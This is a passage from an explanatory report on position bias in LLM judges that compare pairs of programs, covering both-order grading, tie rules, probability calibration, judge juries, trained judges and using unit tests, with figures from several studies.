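If so, a fixed order is the greater danger for routers. Random errors largely cancel in a model's average, which is the part that routers learn well. A fixed order shifts that average, so more data brings the router's estimate closer to the wrong value.

### Labels from running the code

Developers can avoid using a judge where tests exist. They run each model's program, or let a coding agent finish the task and check the result, and record a pass or a fail for each model. Each model is graded separately, so answer order can't affect the label.

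Tests also show whether the cheap model's program is good enough, which a pairwise verdict can't. Suppose two models attempt 1,000 coding tasks with these results:

| Test result | Tasks | Routing label |
|---|---|---|
| Both pass | 600 | cheap model is enough |
| Only the strong model passes | 200 | strong model needed |
| Only the cheap model passes | 50 | cheap model is enough |
| Neither passes | 150 | neither is good enough |

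The strong model is needed on 20% of the tasks. Suppose a judge must name a winner, and it chooses the passing program when only one passes and the first one shown otherwise. If the strong model's program always comes first, the strong model wins 950 comparisons, or 95%. With random order, it wins about 575. Random order removes the advantage of being shown first, but the strong model still wins nearly three times as many comparisons as there are tasks that need it, because the judge has to choose a winner on 750 tasks where the tests find no difference.

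A judge without position bias could produce similar numbers. If the strong model tends to write tidier code, a fair judge will prefer its code on many of the 600 tasks where both programs work. That preference may be justified, but few developers would pay 100 times as much for tidier code. Allowing ties helps only if the judge declares a tie when both programs are good enough.

Labels from tests have their own errors. The usual test for the median task accepts both functions, so the label would always be "cheap model is enough", despite the bug. Tests also don't remove the noise from single attempts. If the cheap model solves a certain task 70% of the time, a label based on one run is wrong 30% of the time, and one based on the majority of five runs is wrong 16% of the time. Recording the share of runs that passed is better still, since a router can learn from that number directly.

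Some router studies use an LLM to grade programs even when unit tests are available. Garg and Sagtani did this for 420 tasks from HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short Python problems that come with tests, and Taberner-Miller did the same for tasks from MBPP. Garg and Sagtani's judge passed 98.8% of the largest model's programs and about 79% of the smallest model's, which would make the larger model worth using on roughly a fifth of the tasks. Running the programs against their tests would show how many of those labels are right.

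## What is gained by grading every pair in both orders?

Without usable tests, the usual defense against position bias is to show the judge each pair in both orders, as Wang's and Zheng's groups proposed in 2023. The versions in use differ mainly in how they treat a pair whose verdict changes. These are the main ones, along with the cheaper option of a single call:

1. Random order, one call. A program picks at random which answer comes first, and the judge's single verdict stands.
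2. Both orders, with disagreement counted as a tie. An answer wins only if it wins both times.
3. Both orders, averaged. Each verdict counts as half a comparison. If the judge returns scores, each answer gets the average of its two scores.
4. Both orders, with inconsistent pairs discarded. The win rate covers only the pairs on which the same answer won both times.

In the earlier example of 100 tasks, model X wins 45 in either order and loses 35 in either order, and the answer shown first wins the other 20. The standard error is calculated as if the tasks were a random sample from a larger pool.

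| Procedure | Calls | Result for model X | Win rate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order, one call | 100 | 45 wins plus about 10 | 55% on average | 5.0 points |
| Disagreement counts as a tie | 200 | 45 wins, 20 ties, 35 losses | 55% | 4.4 points |
| Averaged | 200 | 45 wins, 20 half wins, 35 losses | 55% | 4.4 points |
| Inconsistent pairs discarded | 200 | 45 wins out of 80 | 56% | 5.5 points |

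All four methods remove the advantage of the first slot, at least on average. Counting a split verdict as a tie gives the same win rate here as averaging the two verdicts, because a tie and one win out of two both count as half a win.

The two methods give different results when the judge returns scores. In the earlier example of a judge that adds half a point to the first answer, the copying answer won 8.8 to 8.0 when it came first and lost 8.5 to 8.3 when it came second. The tie rule records a tie. Averaging gives 8.55 to 8.25, because each answer gets the half point once, and the 0.3 difference is the copying answer's lead in the judge's scores before the half point is added. Averaging verdicts without scores can't recover that lead, so the loss of sensitivity described earlier remains.

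The strict rule and averaging also give different results if the judge can call a tie. An answer that wins in one order and ties in the other counts as a tie under the strict rule, but as three quarters of a win under averaging.

### What discarding leaves behind

Discarding the inconsistent pairs raises model X's lead over an even split from 5 points to 6.25. The standard error grows in the same proportion, so the evidence that model X is better is no stronger.

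Discarding the tasks whose verdict depends on answer order may also change the mix of tasks. Suppose 50 of the 100 tasks are short scripts and the other 50 involve databases. Model X wins 30 of the scripts and loses 15, and the verdict on the other 5 depends on order. It wins 15 of the database tasks and loses 20, and the verdict on the other 15 depends on order. Discarding leaves 45 scripts and 35 database tasks, so the benchmark now contains relatively more of the tasks that suit model X. Restoring equal weight to the two kinds lowers its win rate from 56% to 55%.

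Discarding the pairs on which a judge's verdict changes with the order removes mostly close ones. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) finds that close pairs account for most of a judge's inconsistency, and that even a well-calibrated judge often shows this pattern. With Llama-3.1-70B as the judge, only 208 of the 500 programming chats in the study by Mittal's group would remain. Two judges would also keep different pairs, so their results would no longer cover the same tasks.

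Dropping hard cases can make a grading method look more accurate than it is. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reworded the judge's prompt in several ways and compared methods of combining the verdicts. Keeping only the items on which more than half of the versions agreed matched human scores best, with correlations of 0.55 to 0.63 on three datasets, compared with 0.54 to 0.55 for plain averaging. With the dropped items restored and scored by their average verdicts, the method did worse than plain averaging on two of the three datasets. The experiment varied wording rather than answer order, but the same caution applies to any accuracy figure that covers only consistent pairs.

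### A second call or a second task?

Grading every pair in both orders doubles the cost of judging. If more tasks are available, the money may be better spent on grading new tasks once than on grading the same tasks twice. For model X, using 200 calls to grade 200 tasks once each, with the answers in random order, gives a standard error of 3.5 points, compared with 4.4 for grading 100 tasks in both orders. For two models this close, grading in both orders is better only if about half of all verdicts depend on order.

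That calculation leaves out the cost of the answers. Each new task needs a new answer from both models, and a coding agent's attempt can cost far more than a judge's verdict. Many benchmarks also have a fixed set of tasks.

The second call is more useful to someone who needs individual verdicts, such as a developer labeling data to train a router, because a single call can't show which verdicts depend on order. A router trained on averaged labels learns the same probabilities as one trained on random-order labels, with less noise, so its predictions are still pulled toward 50%. Under the tie rule, the developer has to decide what a tie means. If it means "the cheap model is enough", a bug in the cheap model's code that the judge notices in only one order will not count against that model. Discarding the inconsistent pairs leaves the router without examples of the requests that the judge found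 hardest to grade.

### Fairer but no more accurate

*WebDevJudge* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) provides the best test of the tie rule on code. Its pairs of web applications come from WebDev Arena, where users had voted on them. Two experts tried out the running pages and relabeled the pairs using detailed checklists. The final set has 654 pairs, with 269 wins for one side, 276 for the other and 109 ties. The LLM judges saw the code of both pages and, if they could read images, a screenshot of each. They either named a winner or a tie directly, or scored both pages on a list of criteria.

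The table shows how often each judge matched the experts, with one call in a fixed order and with two calls under the tie rule:

| Judge and method | One order | Both orders, disagreement as a tie |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, direct | 70.0% | 68.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, scores | 70.2% | 68.3% |
| GPT-4.1, direct | 68.7% | 68.8% |
| GPT-4.1, scores | 70.3% | 68.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3, direct | 66.7% | 64.2% |
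| DeepSeek-V3, scores | 67.1% | 64.4% |

Agreement fell in five of the six cases. The drops were between 9 and 18 pairs out of 654, so some could be chance, but there is no sign here that doubling the calls made the verdicts more accurate.

A short calculation explains why. Take the pairs on which the judge picks the same slot both times. If the experts named a winner, one of the two verdicts is right, so a single call is right half the time on average, and a tie is always wrong. If the experts called a tie, the tie rule is right and a single call is wrong. Let *t* be the share of these pairs that the experts called a tie. The accuracies on them are then

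$$\text{tie rule: } t, \qquad \text{single call: } \frac{1-t}{2}$$

The tie rule does better only if *t* is more than a third. In WebDevJudge, experts rated a sixth of all pairs as ties. Among the inconsistent pairs, Li and colleagues found that ties were no more common than either wins or losses, so *t* is at most a third.

The tie rule can also help. Soumik (2026), a different paper also called *Judging the Judges*, compared several remedies. On 400 pairs from MT-bench, where the human labels include ties, the rule raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement with people by 4.7 points, but the gain was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. On a test such as LLMBar, where one answer is always clearly better, *t* is zero, so every tie is an error.

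If a tie earns half a point whenever there is a right answer, the score equals the average accuracy of the two single orders, so grading in both orders brings neither a loss nor a gain. Swapping the answers shows which verdicts are doubtful but doesn't correct them.

A test like WebDevJudge also doesn't show the main benefit of using both orders, which is to keep a model from gaining an advantage from its slot. The experts preferred each side about equally often, so a judge's slot preference raises its agreement with them about as often as it lowers it. When GPT-4.1 named winners directly, 15.8% of its verdicts favored the second slot in both orders and 0.9% favored the first, yet reversing the order changed its agreement with the experts by only 0.3 points. On a leaderboard that always showed one model second, the same preference could raise that model's win rate by up to 15 points compared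 with always showing it first. Either the tie rule or averaging would prevent this distortion, even if no single verdict became more accurate.

### Letting the judge answer "Equal"

A judge that can't tell two answers apart might flip less often if it can call them equal. Zarei's group tested this on news summaries in the study published in November 2026. Each of four judges graded the same 1,200 swap pairs twice, once with the article above the summaries and once with it below. When the judges had to pick a winner, they flipped on 24% to 53% of the pairs.

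Letting judges answer "Equal" reduced strict reversals in seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout. But judges often used the option in only one of the two orders, and the share of pairs with any disagreement rose in six of the eight combinations. There were also fewer usable results. With the article first, GPT-5-mini picked the same summary in both orders on 73% of pairs when it had to choose, but on only 48% when it could call a tie.

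Zarei and colleagues had more success when they combined the option with a written analysis. The judge first described each summary separately against four criteria, without naming a winner. It then compared the two summaries on each criterion, using the same descriptions in both orders, so the order could not affect the descriptions themselves. These are the results with the article first, with all four criteria combined:

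| Judge | Any disagreement, before | Any disagreement, after | Same winner in both orders, before | Same winner in both orders, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 73.8% | 36.0% | 26.2% | 13.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 40.3% | 18.2% | 59.7% | 14.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 32.8% | 11.4% | 67.2% | 25.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 40.3% | 18.1% | 59.7% | 23.2% |

"Before" means a forced choice on each criterion without the analysis. Across both layouts, the combination cut disagreement by 44% to 65%. But most of the pairs became ties in both orders, and the share in which the same summary won both times fell sharply. Even when GPT-4o-mini still named a winner in both orders, 42% to 51% of its choices, depending on the layout, went to the same slot rather than the same summary.

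The study has no human labels to show whether all those ties are right. The summaries were so alike that many may have been equally good. With programs, a stable tie could also mean that the judge missed a bug both times. A report of a low disagreement rate should therefore also give the share of pairs where the same answer won in both orders, since a judge that always answered "Equal" would have a disagreement rate of zero.

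### How many pairs does the rule affect?

The tie rule is rarely needed on easy comparisons but often needed on hard ones. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces SAGE, a test that needs no right answers. It has 650 general questions with six answers each, and the judge compares all 15 pairs of answers to each question in both orders, which takes 19,500 calls. In a first check on 1,120 pairs, the two verdicts were inconsistent 25.3% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 44.4% for Qwen3-4B and 76.2% for Llama-3-8B. These rates include pairs judged a tie in only one order, so they are higher than the rates of strict reversal.

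The full test has an easy version, in which six models of very different ability wrote the answers, and a hard version, in which Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all six answers.

| Who graded | Inconsistent, easy version | Inconsistent, hard version |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| GPT-5 Chat | 14.3% | 43.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 16.4% | 50.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22.1% | 57.3% |
| People | 14.5% | 33.2% |

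The human figures come from 20 graduate-level graders and a sample of 50 questions. Different people saw each order so that no one would remember an earlier choice. The figures therefore mix the effect of order with ordinary disagreement between people. The LLM judges' figures also include random variation, because Feng and colleagues ran the judges at their default settings.

Choosing the best of several programs from one coding model resembles the hard version. If the same rates applied, the tie rule would leave at least half of GPT-4o-mini's comparisons without a winner. The rule would affect far fewer pairs on a leaderboard of models that differ widely in ability, where the result is less often in doubt.

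### Spending more calls on the unstable pairs

More calls can break some of these ties if they cover both orders. Repeating a single order is a poor substitute. Huang, Song and Chen (2026) tested judges of edited images in *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* and found that swapping the images reversed up to 60.9% of verdicts, while repeating identical requests reversed between 1% and 10.5%.

Most pairs don't need extra calls. In the repeated comparisons of *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same verdict all ten times on 76% to 82% of questions, depending on the answer order, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did so on 92.5%. Repeating every pair a fixed number of times, such as the eleven votes that Yagubyan's data suggest for a stable verdict, therefore wastes most of the calls.

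In July 2025, researchers at Spotify published a way to decide pair by pair. Vardasbi, Penha and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Repetition for Mitigating Position Bias in LLM-Based Ranking*, use this rule:

1. Ask the judge once in each order.
2. If one answer has more votes, stop and declare it the winner.
3. If the votes are level, ask once more in each order and count all the votes again.
4. After 12 rounds, or 24 calls, record a tie.

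Suppose that on the median task, the judge votes for whichever answer comes first in each of the first two rounds, leaving the score at 2–2. In the third round, it votes for the copying answer in both orders. The copying answer now leads 4–2 after six judge calls.

Stopping at the first lead is safe if the verdict in one of the two orders never varies. Suppose the copying answer always wins when it comes first. It then gets at least one vote in every round, and the in-place answer gets at most one, so once the in-place answer falls behind, it can never catch up. Vardasbi and colleagues found that this condition nearly always held, with verdicts varying in both orders on only 0.7% to 6.3% of pairs, depending on the model and dataset. They attribute this to the judge's slot preference and its opinion of the answers favoring the same answer in one of the orders.

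The table shows what the rule does in three cases if the calls are independent:

| Copying answer wins when first / second | One call per order, disagreement as a tie | Stopping rule | Average calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% / 50% | copying 50%, tie 50% | copying nearly always | 4 |
| 90% / 50% | copying 45%, in-place 5%, tie 50% | copying 90%, in-place 10% | 4 |
| 100% / 0% | always a tie | always a tie | 24 |

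In the middle row, verdicts vary in both orders, so the rule sometimes picks an answer that would have lost if voting had continued. In the bottom row, it uses 24 calls on a pair that two calls had already shown to be tied. This could happen often with a judge like GPT-4o-mini, which in the summary study rarely changed its verdict unless the order changed.

Vardasbi and colleagues tested three unnamed models on search results and on four sets of preferred and rejected answers. The rule needed 3.1 to 9.4 calls per pair on average and was as accurate as a majority vote over all 24 calls. Both were more accurate than one call per order. One of the four sets covers Python programming, and the three models gave the same verdict in all 24 calls on 69%, 56% and 31% of its 1,003 pairs. Agreement across 24 calls is a stricter standard than consistency on a single swap, but the results still mean that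 many Python comparisons would need more than two calls.

A second version tries to recognize hopeless ties early. Let *g* be the gap between the two answers' shares of the votes. Over 12 rounds, the losing answer would get about 12(1 − *g*) votes. Every round that leaves the score level gives it one of those votes, so the score can stay level for at most that many rounds, and the rule can stop after

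$$12(1-g)+1$$

rounds. With a gap of 0.5, that is 7 rounds instead of 12. The researchers estimated *g* from the confidence that the judge reported with its verdicts, after checking on a tenth of the pairs how confidence related to the real gap. This lowered the average to between 2.4 and 4.7 calls, with a slight loss of accuracy.

For other judges, though, confidence may be a weak guide to whether a verdict will change with the order. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026), judges compared search passages in both orders. On about three quarters of the pairs with contradictory verdicts, the judge was more than 95% confident both times.

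### The same wrong answer twice

A judge that gives the same verdict in both orders is more likely to be right, but how much more depends on how often it makes the same mistake in both. Suppose a judge is right 75% of the time in each order. If its errors were independent, it would be right on 90% of the pairs where its two verdicts agree. If it were instead wrong in both orders on 20% of pairs, it would be right in both on 70% and inconsistent on 10%, so only 78% of its consistent verdicts would be right.

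Claude Sonnet 4 in *WebDevJudge* is close to the second case. It gave consistent direct verdicts on 89.6% of pairs but matched the experts on only 68.6% under the tie rule, so it was consistent but wrong on at least 21% of the 654 pairs, or about 137. On some of these, it named a winner where the experts saw a tie. At most 77% of its consistent verdicts were right, compared with 70% of its verdicts from a single order.

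Adding other judges has the same limitation. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured how often ten LLM judges made the same mistakes. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.21, so the ten judges provided only about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones. Two verdicts from one judge come from the same model and nearly the same prompt, so their errors are probably even more correlated.

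Transitive verdicts don't prove correctness either. When forced to choose, Zarei's judges picked the same winner in both orders for all three pairs in 117 to 365 of 800 sets of three summaries. At most 1.7% of those sets contained a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. But a judge that always preferred the summary with the longest words would produce no cycles.

For code, the shared mistakes are often bugs that the judge can't detect, like the in-place sorting in the median task. If the judge picks the in-place answer in both orders, every two-order procedure will record a win for the buggy function, and extra calls will only repeat the mistake.

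## Can calibration, better judges or running the code do more?

Grading a pair of answers in both orders can reveal an unstable verdict, but it often leaves no winner. To pick one, a developer can look at the probabilities behind the judge's verdicts, use a better judge, or run the two programs.

### The probabilities behind the verdict

Before a judge writes "A" or "B", it assigns a probability to each. Suppose it assigns these on the median task, where A is always the answer shown first:

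| Answer shown first | Probability of "A" | Probability of the copying answer |
|---|---|---|
| copying | 80% | 80% |
| in-place | 60% | 40% |

The judge picks "A" in both orders, so the tie rule records a tie. But the judge is more confident in A when A is the copying answer. Averaging its confidence over the two orders gives the copying answer 60%, so that answer wins.

Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, write this average as

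$$p'_{ij} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(p_{ij} + (1 - p_{ji})\right)$$

where *p*ᵢⱼ is the probability that answer *i* beats answer *j* when *i* comes first, and *p*ⱼᵢ is the probability that *j* beats *i* when *j* comes first. For the median task, that is ½(0.80 + 1 − 0.60) = 0.60. If the judge gave "A" 80% in both orders, the result would be 50%, and the probabilities would contain no preference to recover.

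Wang, Zhang and Choi tested how much this helps. They either took a verdict in each order and combined the two, or averaged the probabilities from both orders and took a single verdict. The judges wrote an explanation before each verdict and could call a tie, which counted as half right.

| Judge and test set | Verdicts first | Probabilities first |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, RewardBench | 56.7% | 73.1% |
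| Llama-3.1-8B, MT-bench | 57.5% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4o, RewardBench | 88.1% | 88.4% |
| GPT-4o, MT-bench | 86.1% | 86.5% |

The two methods can differ only on pairs where the judge contradicts itself. If each of those pairs had counted as a tie, a 16-point gain would require contradictions on at least a third of all pairs. Llama's contradictory verdicts evidently still contained a lot of information about which answer was better.

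GPT-4o gained little, partly because written explanations leave few intermediate probabilities to average, as they also do when answers are scored separately. On RewardBench, its probabilities differed between the two orders by an average of about 0.09, with or without an explanation. The average squared difference was 0.083 with an explanation and 0.037 without. When the plain and squared averages are almost equal, nearly every difference is close to 0 or 1. So after writing an explanation, GPT-4o usually either kept its verdict or reversed it completely, and averaging the two probabilities from a complete reversal gives 50%.

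### Correcting the probabilities in advance

Averaging takes two calls for every pair. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *CalibraEval*, instead learn a correction from a sample of pairs and apply it to single calls. They show the judge each sample pair in three layouts and record the probability of "A":

| Shown first | Shown second | Probability of "A" |
|---|---|---|
| A: copying answer | B: in-place answer | *s*₀ |
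| B: in-place answer | A: copying answer | *s*₁ |
| A: in-place answer | B: copying answer | *s*₂ |

A computer then looks for a curve *g*, which turns each raw probability into a corrected one, that minimizes the sum over all sample pairs of

$$[g(s_0)+g(s_2)-1]^2 + [g(s_0)-g(s_1)]^2 - \lambda\,[g(s_0)-g(s_2)]^2$$

The first term penalizes the curve if the two answers' chances of winning as A don't add up to 1. The second penalizes it if moving an answer changes its chance of winning while its letter stays the same. The third, with λ set to 0.5, rewards a clear difference between the answers. Without it, a curve that turned every probability into 50% would receive no penalty, even though it couldn't tell the answers apart. None of the terms depends on knowing which answer is right, so the method needs no human labels.

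The curve also must never give a higher raw probability a lower corrected one. In the median example, it should correct 80% and 60% to values that add up to 100%, which puts the first above 50% and the second below it. The copying answer then wins in both orders.

For a choice between two answers, an order-preserving curve only moves the cutoff for choosing "A", for example from 50% to 70%. That resolves the median pair, but the verdict still flips on a pair where "A" gets 95% in one order and 85% in the other, because both are above the new cutoff. A single cutoff also can't correct a judge that favors the first slot on some pairs and the second on others, as Gemini 1.5 Flash did on MT-bench.

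Li and colleagues measured agreement between the layouts with a version of kappa, which corrects for chance. These are averages over RewardBench, MT-bench and a third general test set:

| Judge | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.236 | 0.276 |
| Qwen-14B | 0.287 | 0.357 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.311 | 0.392 |
| ChatGPT | 0.407 | 0.458 |
| Qwen-72B | 0.775 | 0.800 |
| GPT-4o | 0.781 | 0.785 |

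The weaker judges improved most but remained very inconsistent, and GPT-4o barely changed. On RewardBench, ChatGPT's accuracy rose from 65.3% to 67.1%. Simply telling the judges to ignore order and length lowered average agreement for five of the six. RewardBench contains code pairs, but the published scores combine them with the other pairs.

Where the method works, it needs few extra calls. For ChatGPT, a sample of 10% of the pairs brought more than 85% of the improvement. With 1,000 pairs, that means 1,200 calls (300 for the sample and 900 for the rest), compared with 2,000 for grading everything in both orders. However, this result comes from only one judge and one set of letters. The developer also needs access to the judge's probabilities, which many commercial services restrict or don't provide.

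### Weighing the members of a jury

A jury is a group of LLM judges whose verdicts a program combines. Qian and colleagues had a jury of eight open models compare summaries and chat replies, and averaged each judge's probabilities over both answer orders. They then fitted a Bradley–Terry model to the results. Like OSCAR's model, it estimates each judge's sensitivity, but it has no slot term. More sensitive judges have more influence on the ranking, and the method needs no human labels.

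On news summaries, Qian and colleagues found a correlation with human rankings of 0.452 when they averaged the judges' probabilities directly, 0.494 when they used an ordinary Bradley–Terry model and 0.505 when they included the sensitivities. The best single judge, Gemma-2-9B, reached 0.504 on its own. Combining the judges was therefore no better than using the best one, but it didn't require knowing which one was best.

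The sensitivities mostly reflect how consistent each judge is, since they correlated at about 0.9 with how rarely a judge's preferences formed a cycle. A consistent judge can still be wrong. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that a bias shared by most of the judges would remain in the ranking. *CARE* (2026) warns that combining several judges can compound their biases in ways that fixes for a single judge don't address.

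### Stronger judges and repeated votes

Using a stronger judge usually reduces position bias. In July 2026, Yang and colleagues compared judges by swapping the order of the answers in LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs designed to mislead judges. The smallest Qwen3 model changed its verdict on 32.0% of pairs, while the four MiniMax releases changed theirs on 11.7% to 14.7%. The newest release, MiniMax-M2.7, had the 14.7% rate.

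Across eight judges, accuracy and flip rate had a correlation of −0.96. The correlation is partly arithmetic, because a judge that makes few errors has few verdicts that can flip. It also comes from a single test set, LLMBar, and no judge was best on all four sets in the study, so a developer can't assume that a judge with a low flip rate on LLMBar will also have a low one on code.

Asking the same judge several times and taking a majority vote sounds like a cheap alternative. But different judges often make the same mistakes, and one judge's votes share even more of them. If any two votes have an error correlation of ρ, then *K* votes are worth about

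$$\frac{K}{1 + (K-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Yang and colleagues measured correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 judges on LLMBar and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax. Five votes are then worth about 1.0 independent votes from Qwen3 and 1.3 or 1.4 from MiniMax. For the smallest Qwen3 model, going from one vote to five raised accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%. Juries of different models also did worse than independent errors would predict.

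Letting two judges debate produced much larger changes. When the smallest Qwen3 model debated the much stronger GLM-5.1, the final verdicts were 32 points more accurate than the first-round verdicts. But the software counted any unreadable first-round verdict as a vote for A, and it didn't save the judges' replies. Some of the gain may therefore have come from replacing these automatic votes, and Yang and colleagues don't treat the gain as evidence that debate works.

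### Training a judge to agree with itself

Developers can also train a judge to give the same verdict in both orders. Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this at Meta in *J1*, using reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many responses and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. They built 22,000 pairs of good and bad answers from chat requests and mathematics problems. The judge wrote out its reasoning, named a winner and earned a reward if it picked the good answer.

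They tried three versions of this training on Llama-3.1-8B. In the first, the judge saw each pair in one random order. In the other two, it saw each pair in both orders, with either a separate reward for each verdict or a reward only if both verdicts were right. The test set, PPE Correctness, has about 12,700 pairs on mathematics, science, code and following instructions.

| Judge | Right in both orders | Flip rate |
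|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, untrained | 30.2% | 44.1% |
| One random order | 38.3% | 36.7% |
| Both orders, separate rewards | 39.1% | 36.8% |
| Both orders, joint reward | 43.9% | 28.7% |

Seeing both orders made almost no difference by itself. The joint reward cut the flip rate by eight points but did not make the judge more accurate, with accuracy averaged over the two orders at 58.8% with separate rewards and 58.3% with the joint one. The share of pairs it got right both times rose by about five points, but the share it got wrong both times also rose, from roughly 24% to 27%. The lower flip rate would help a leaderboard, because fewer results would depend on which answer came first, but it would do little for someone who needs the right verdict on a particular pair.

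Whitehouse and colleagues also used the same pairs to train judges that score one answer at a time, rewarding them for giving the better answer the higher score. The 8B judge tied on only 9.4% of pairs and the 70B judge on 13.7%, compared with 37% to 60% for the untrained judges in *CodeJudgeBench*. The tests differ, but training probably explains much of the gap. Whitehouse and colleagues conclude that separate scoring beats comparison, because the 8B judge was right on 53.8% of pairs when it scored answers separately, but right in both orders on at most 43.9% when it compared them. These figures count every flip and every tie as a failure. If ties count as half a point, separate scoring reaches 58.5%, about the same as the comparing judges' average accuracy.

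On the code pairs, which come from short Python problems, the 8B judge that compares two programs was 53.1% accurate, barely above chance. The 70B version reached 66.0%, up from 59.6% before training. Two reward models that score each program separately did slightly better, at 68.8% and 69.1%. These accuracies come from a single random order, so they don't show how often the trained judges changed their verdict on code when the order was swapped.

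### A judge trained on test results

In *JURIST*, Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small judge specifically for code. Unit tests determined which programs in the training data worked, so no person or LLM had to label them. The trained judge reads the programs without running them. It compares them in pairs, explains each choice, and selects the program with the most votes.

Its training data came mostly from older, easier problems and weaker coding models, a mismatch that may also have held back AceCodeRM. Qin and colleagues therefore used a small set of newer, harder problems, with programs from stronger models, to decide how much each older example should count. This raised accuracy on hard problems to 71.6%, compared with 67.7% when they added the newer examples to the training data instead.

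They tested the judge on 131 recent problems from LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of programming-contest tasks. DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale, an open reasoning model, wrote four programs for each problem.

| How the program was chosen | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| At random | 76.0% |
| DeepSeek GRM, 16 billion parameters | 83.2% |
| JURIST, 1.7 billion parameters | 84.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 86.3% |
| A working program whenever there is one | 87.0% |

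Only two problems separate each of the three judges from the next. All four programs passed on 83 problems and none did on 17, so the choice mattered on only 31. On those 31, JURIST chose a working program about 90% of the time, compared with about 53% for random choice. This is strong evidence that JURIST can recognize working code, but not enough to rank it against the other two judges. Its main advantage is cost. One run through the test cost 23 cents, while the Claude judges cost $63 to $106.

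These are accuracy figures, so they don't show how often JURIST would change its verdict if the programs were swapped. Its training also rewards agreement with the tests, so it isn't rewarded for finding bugs the tests miss, such as the in-place sorting.

### Letting the programs decide

Even a well-trained judge has to infer from the text what a program does, while running the program shows it directly. The median task needs a test that also checks the caller's list:

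```python
data = [3, 1, 2]
assert median(data) == 2
assert data == [3, 1, 2]
```

The copying answer passes. The in-place answer returns the right number but fails on the last line because `data` is now `[1, 2, 3]`. The result is the same whichever answer comes first, so no judge is needed.

Developers can use results like this in several ways:

1. **Tests before the judge.** The developer runs the same tests on both programs. If only one passes, it wins, and the judge sees only the remaining pairs, in both orders.
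2. **Results in the prompt.** The judge reads the test results or an execution trace, which is a record of the variables' values as the program runs. A trace of the in-place answer would show the list changing at `values.sort()`.
3. **A judge with tools.** The judge writes and runs its own tests, which is useful when none exist.

Only the first method guarantees that order can't affect the pairs the tests settle. With the other two, the judge still reads the programs and results in some order, though a clear failure should usually outweigh a preference for one slot. When the answers are swapped, each program's results must move with it, because a note attached to a slot can strongly influence a judge, as *Bias in the Loop* showed.

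A judge that writes its own tests can make mistakes in them. In *CodeJudgeBench*, Qwen3-14B was less accurate at choosing between two unit tests than between two programs. The judge should also run every test on both programs, or it may examine one more closely than the other.

It is hard to say how much running the code reduces flipping, because the largest swap tests on code, *CodeJudgeBench* and *Bias in the Loop*, only let judges read the programs. In the LiveCodeBench figures, tests separate the four programs on 31 of 131 problems, or 24%. In the earlier example of 1,000 coding tasks, exactly one program passed on 250. If order decides a fifth of a judge's verdicts, running the tests first leaves the judge 750 tasks and lowers order-dependent results from 200 to 150. The reduction may be smaller in practice, since the remaining pairs are probably closer in quality and more likely to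 flip.

### When the tests are wrong

A faulty test that rejects the better program will do so in either order, so swapping the answers won't reveal the mistake. OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro found many such faults. According to Epoch AI's September 2026 page on SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had already said in February that many of the tests it audited in that older benchmark rejected correct solutions.

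A judge can sometimes catch a bad test if it sees the task description and the failure message as well as the result. If the test requires a function name that the description never mentions, the failure is weak evidence against the program. But a judge that is free to overrule tests may also excuse real failures, so a person should check a sample of the failures it overrules.

Even sound tests don't measure readability or how well the code fits the rest of the project, so comparisons of those qualities still depend on a judge's opinion and on the order of the answers.

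### Checking a judge before use

A judge may do well on one kind of task and badly on another, so it makes sense to test it first on the kind of material it will grade. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) describes free software for this from RAND, a nonprofit research organization. The user supplies graded answers, the judge model and its instructions. The software makes altered copies of the answers, which a person can review, and the judge grades them all.

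The software alters answers in ways that should change the grade, such as rewriting a good answer so that it breaks the rules, and in ways that should not, such as paraphrasing or adding blank lines. It also resubmits identical answers to measure random variation.

Dev and colleagues tried it on four judges, with ten answers from each of three general benchmarks. The table shows how often the judges gave the expected grade, averaged over the four:

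| Change to the answer | FORTRESS | HarmBench | PERSUADE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, graded again | 83% | 68% | 38% |
| Layout only | 78% | 56% | 43% |
| Paraphrase | 58% | 72% | 60% |

In FORTRESS and HarmBench, judges decide whether an answer is harmful, and in PERSUADE they grade school essays from 1 to 6. The first row casts doubt on Dev and colleagues' conclusion that layout affects judges more than wording does. On PERSUADE, the judges missed the expected grade more often on unchanged essays than on essays with a new layout, so layout can't be the main problem there. On FORTRESS, paraphrasing hurt the judges' scores more than changing the layout did. Each test also has only ten answers, so a single grade can move a judge's score by up to ten points.

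The software can also alter records of an AI agent's work, which are closer to how coding agents operate. It planted violations in 16 such records, and Claude Opus 4.5 missed five of them. People had to correct 14 of the 16 records before the test, so anyone who builds similar tests for code should allow time for review.

For code, some of the alterations need replacing. One of the layout changes adds spaces at the start of lines, which is harmless in an essay but can change what a Python program does or stop it from running. Renaming variables is safer and should not change the grade, while replacing the copying median function with the in-place one should lower it. The tests that Dev and colleagues describe also don't include swapping two answers, so a developer who plans to use pairwise grading has to add a swap test, with repeated calls in the same order as a baseline.
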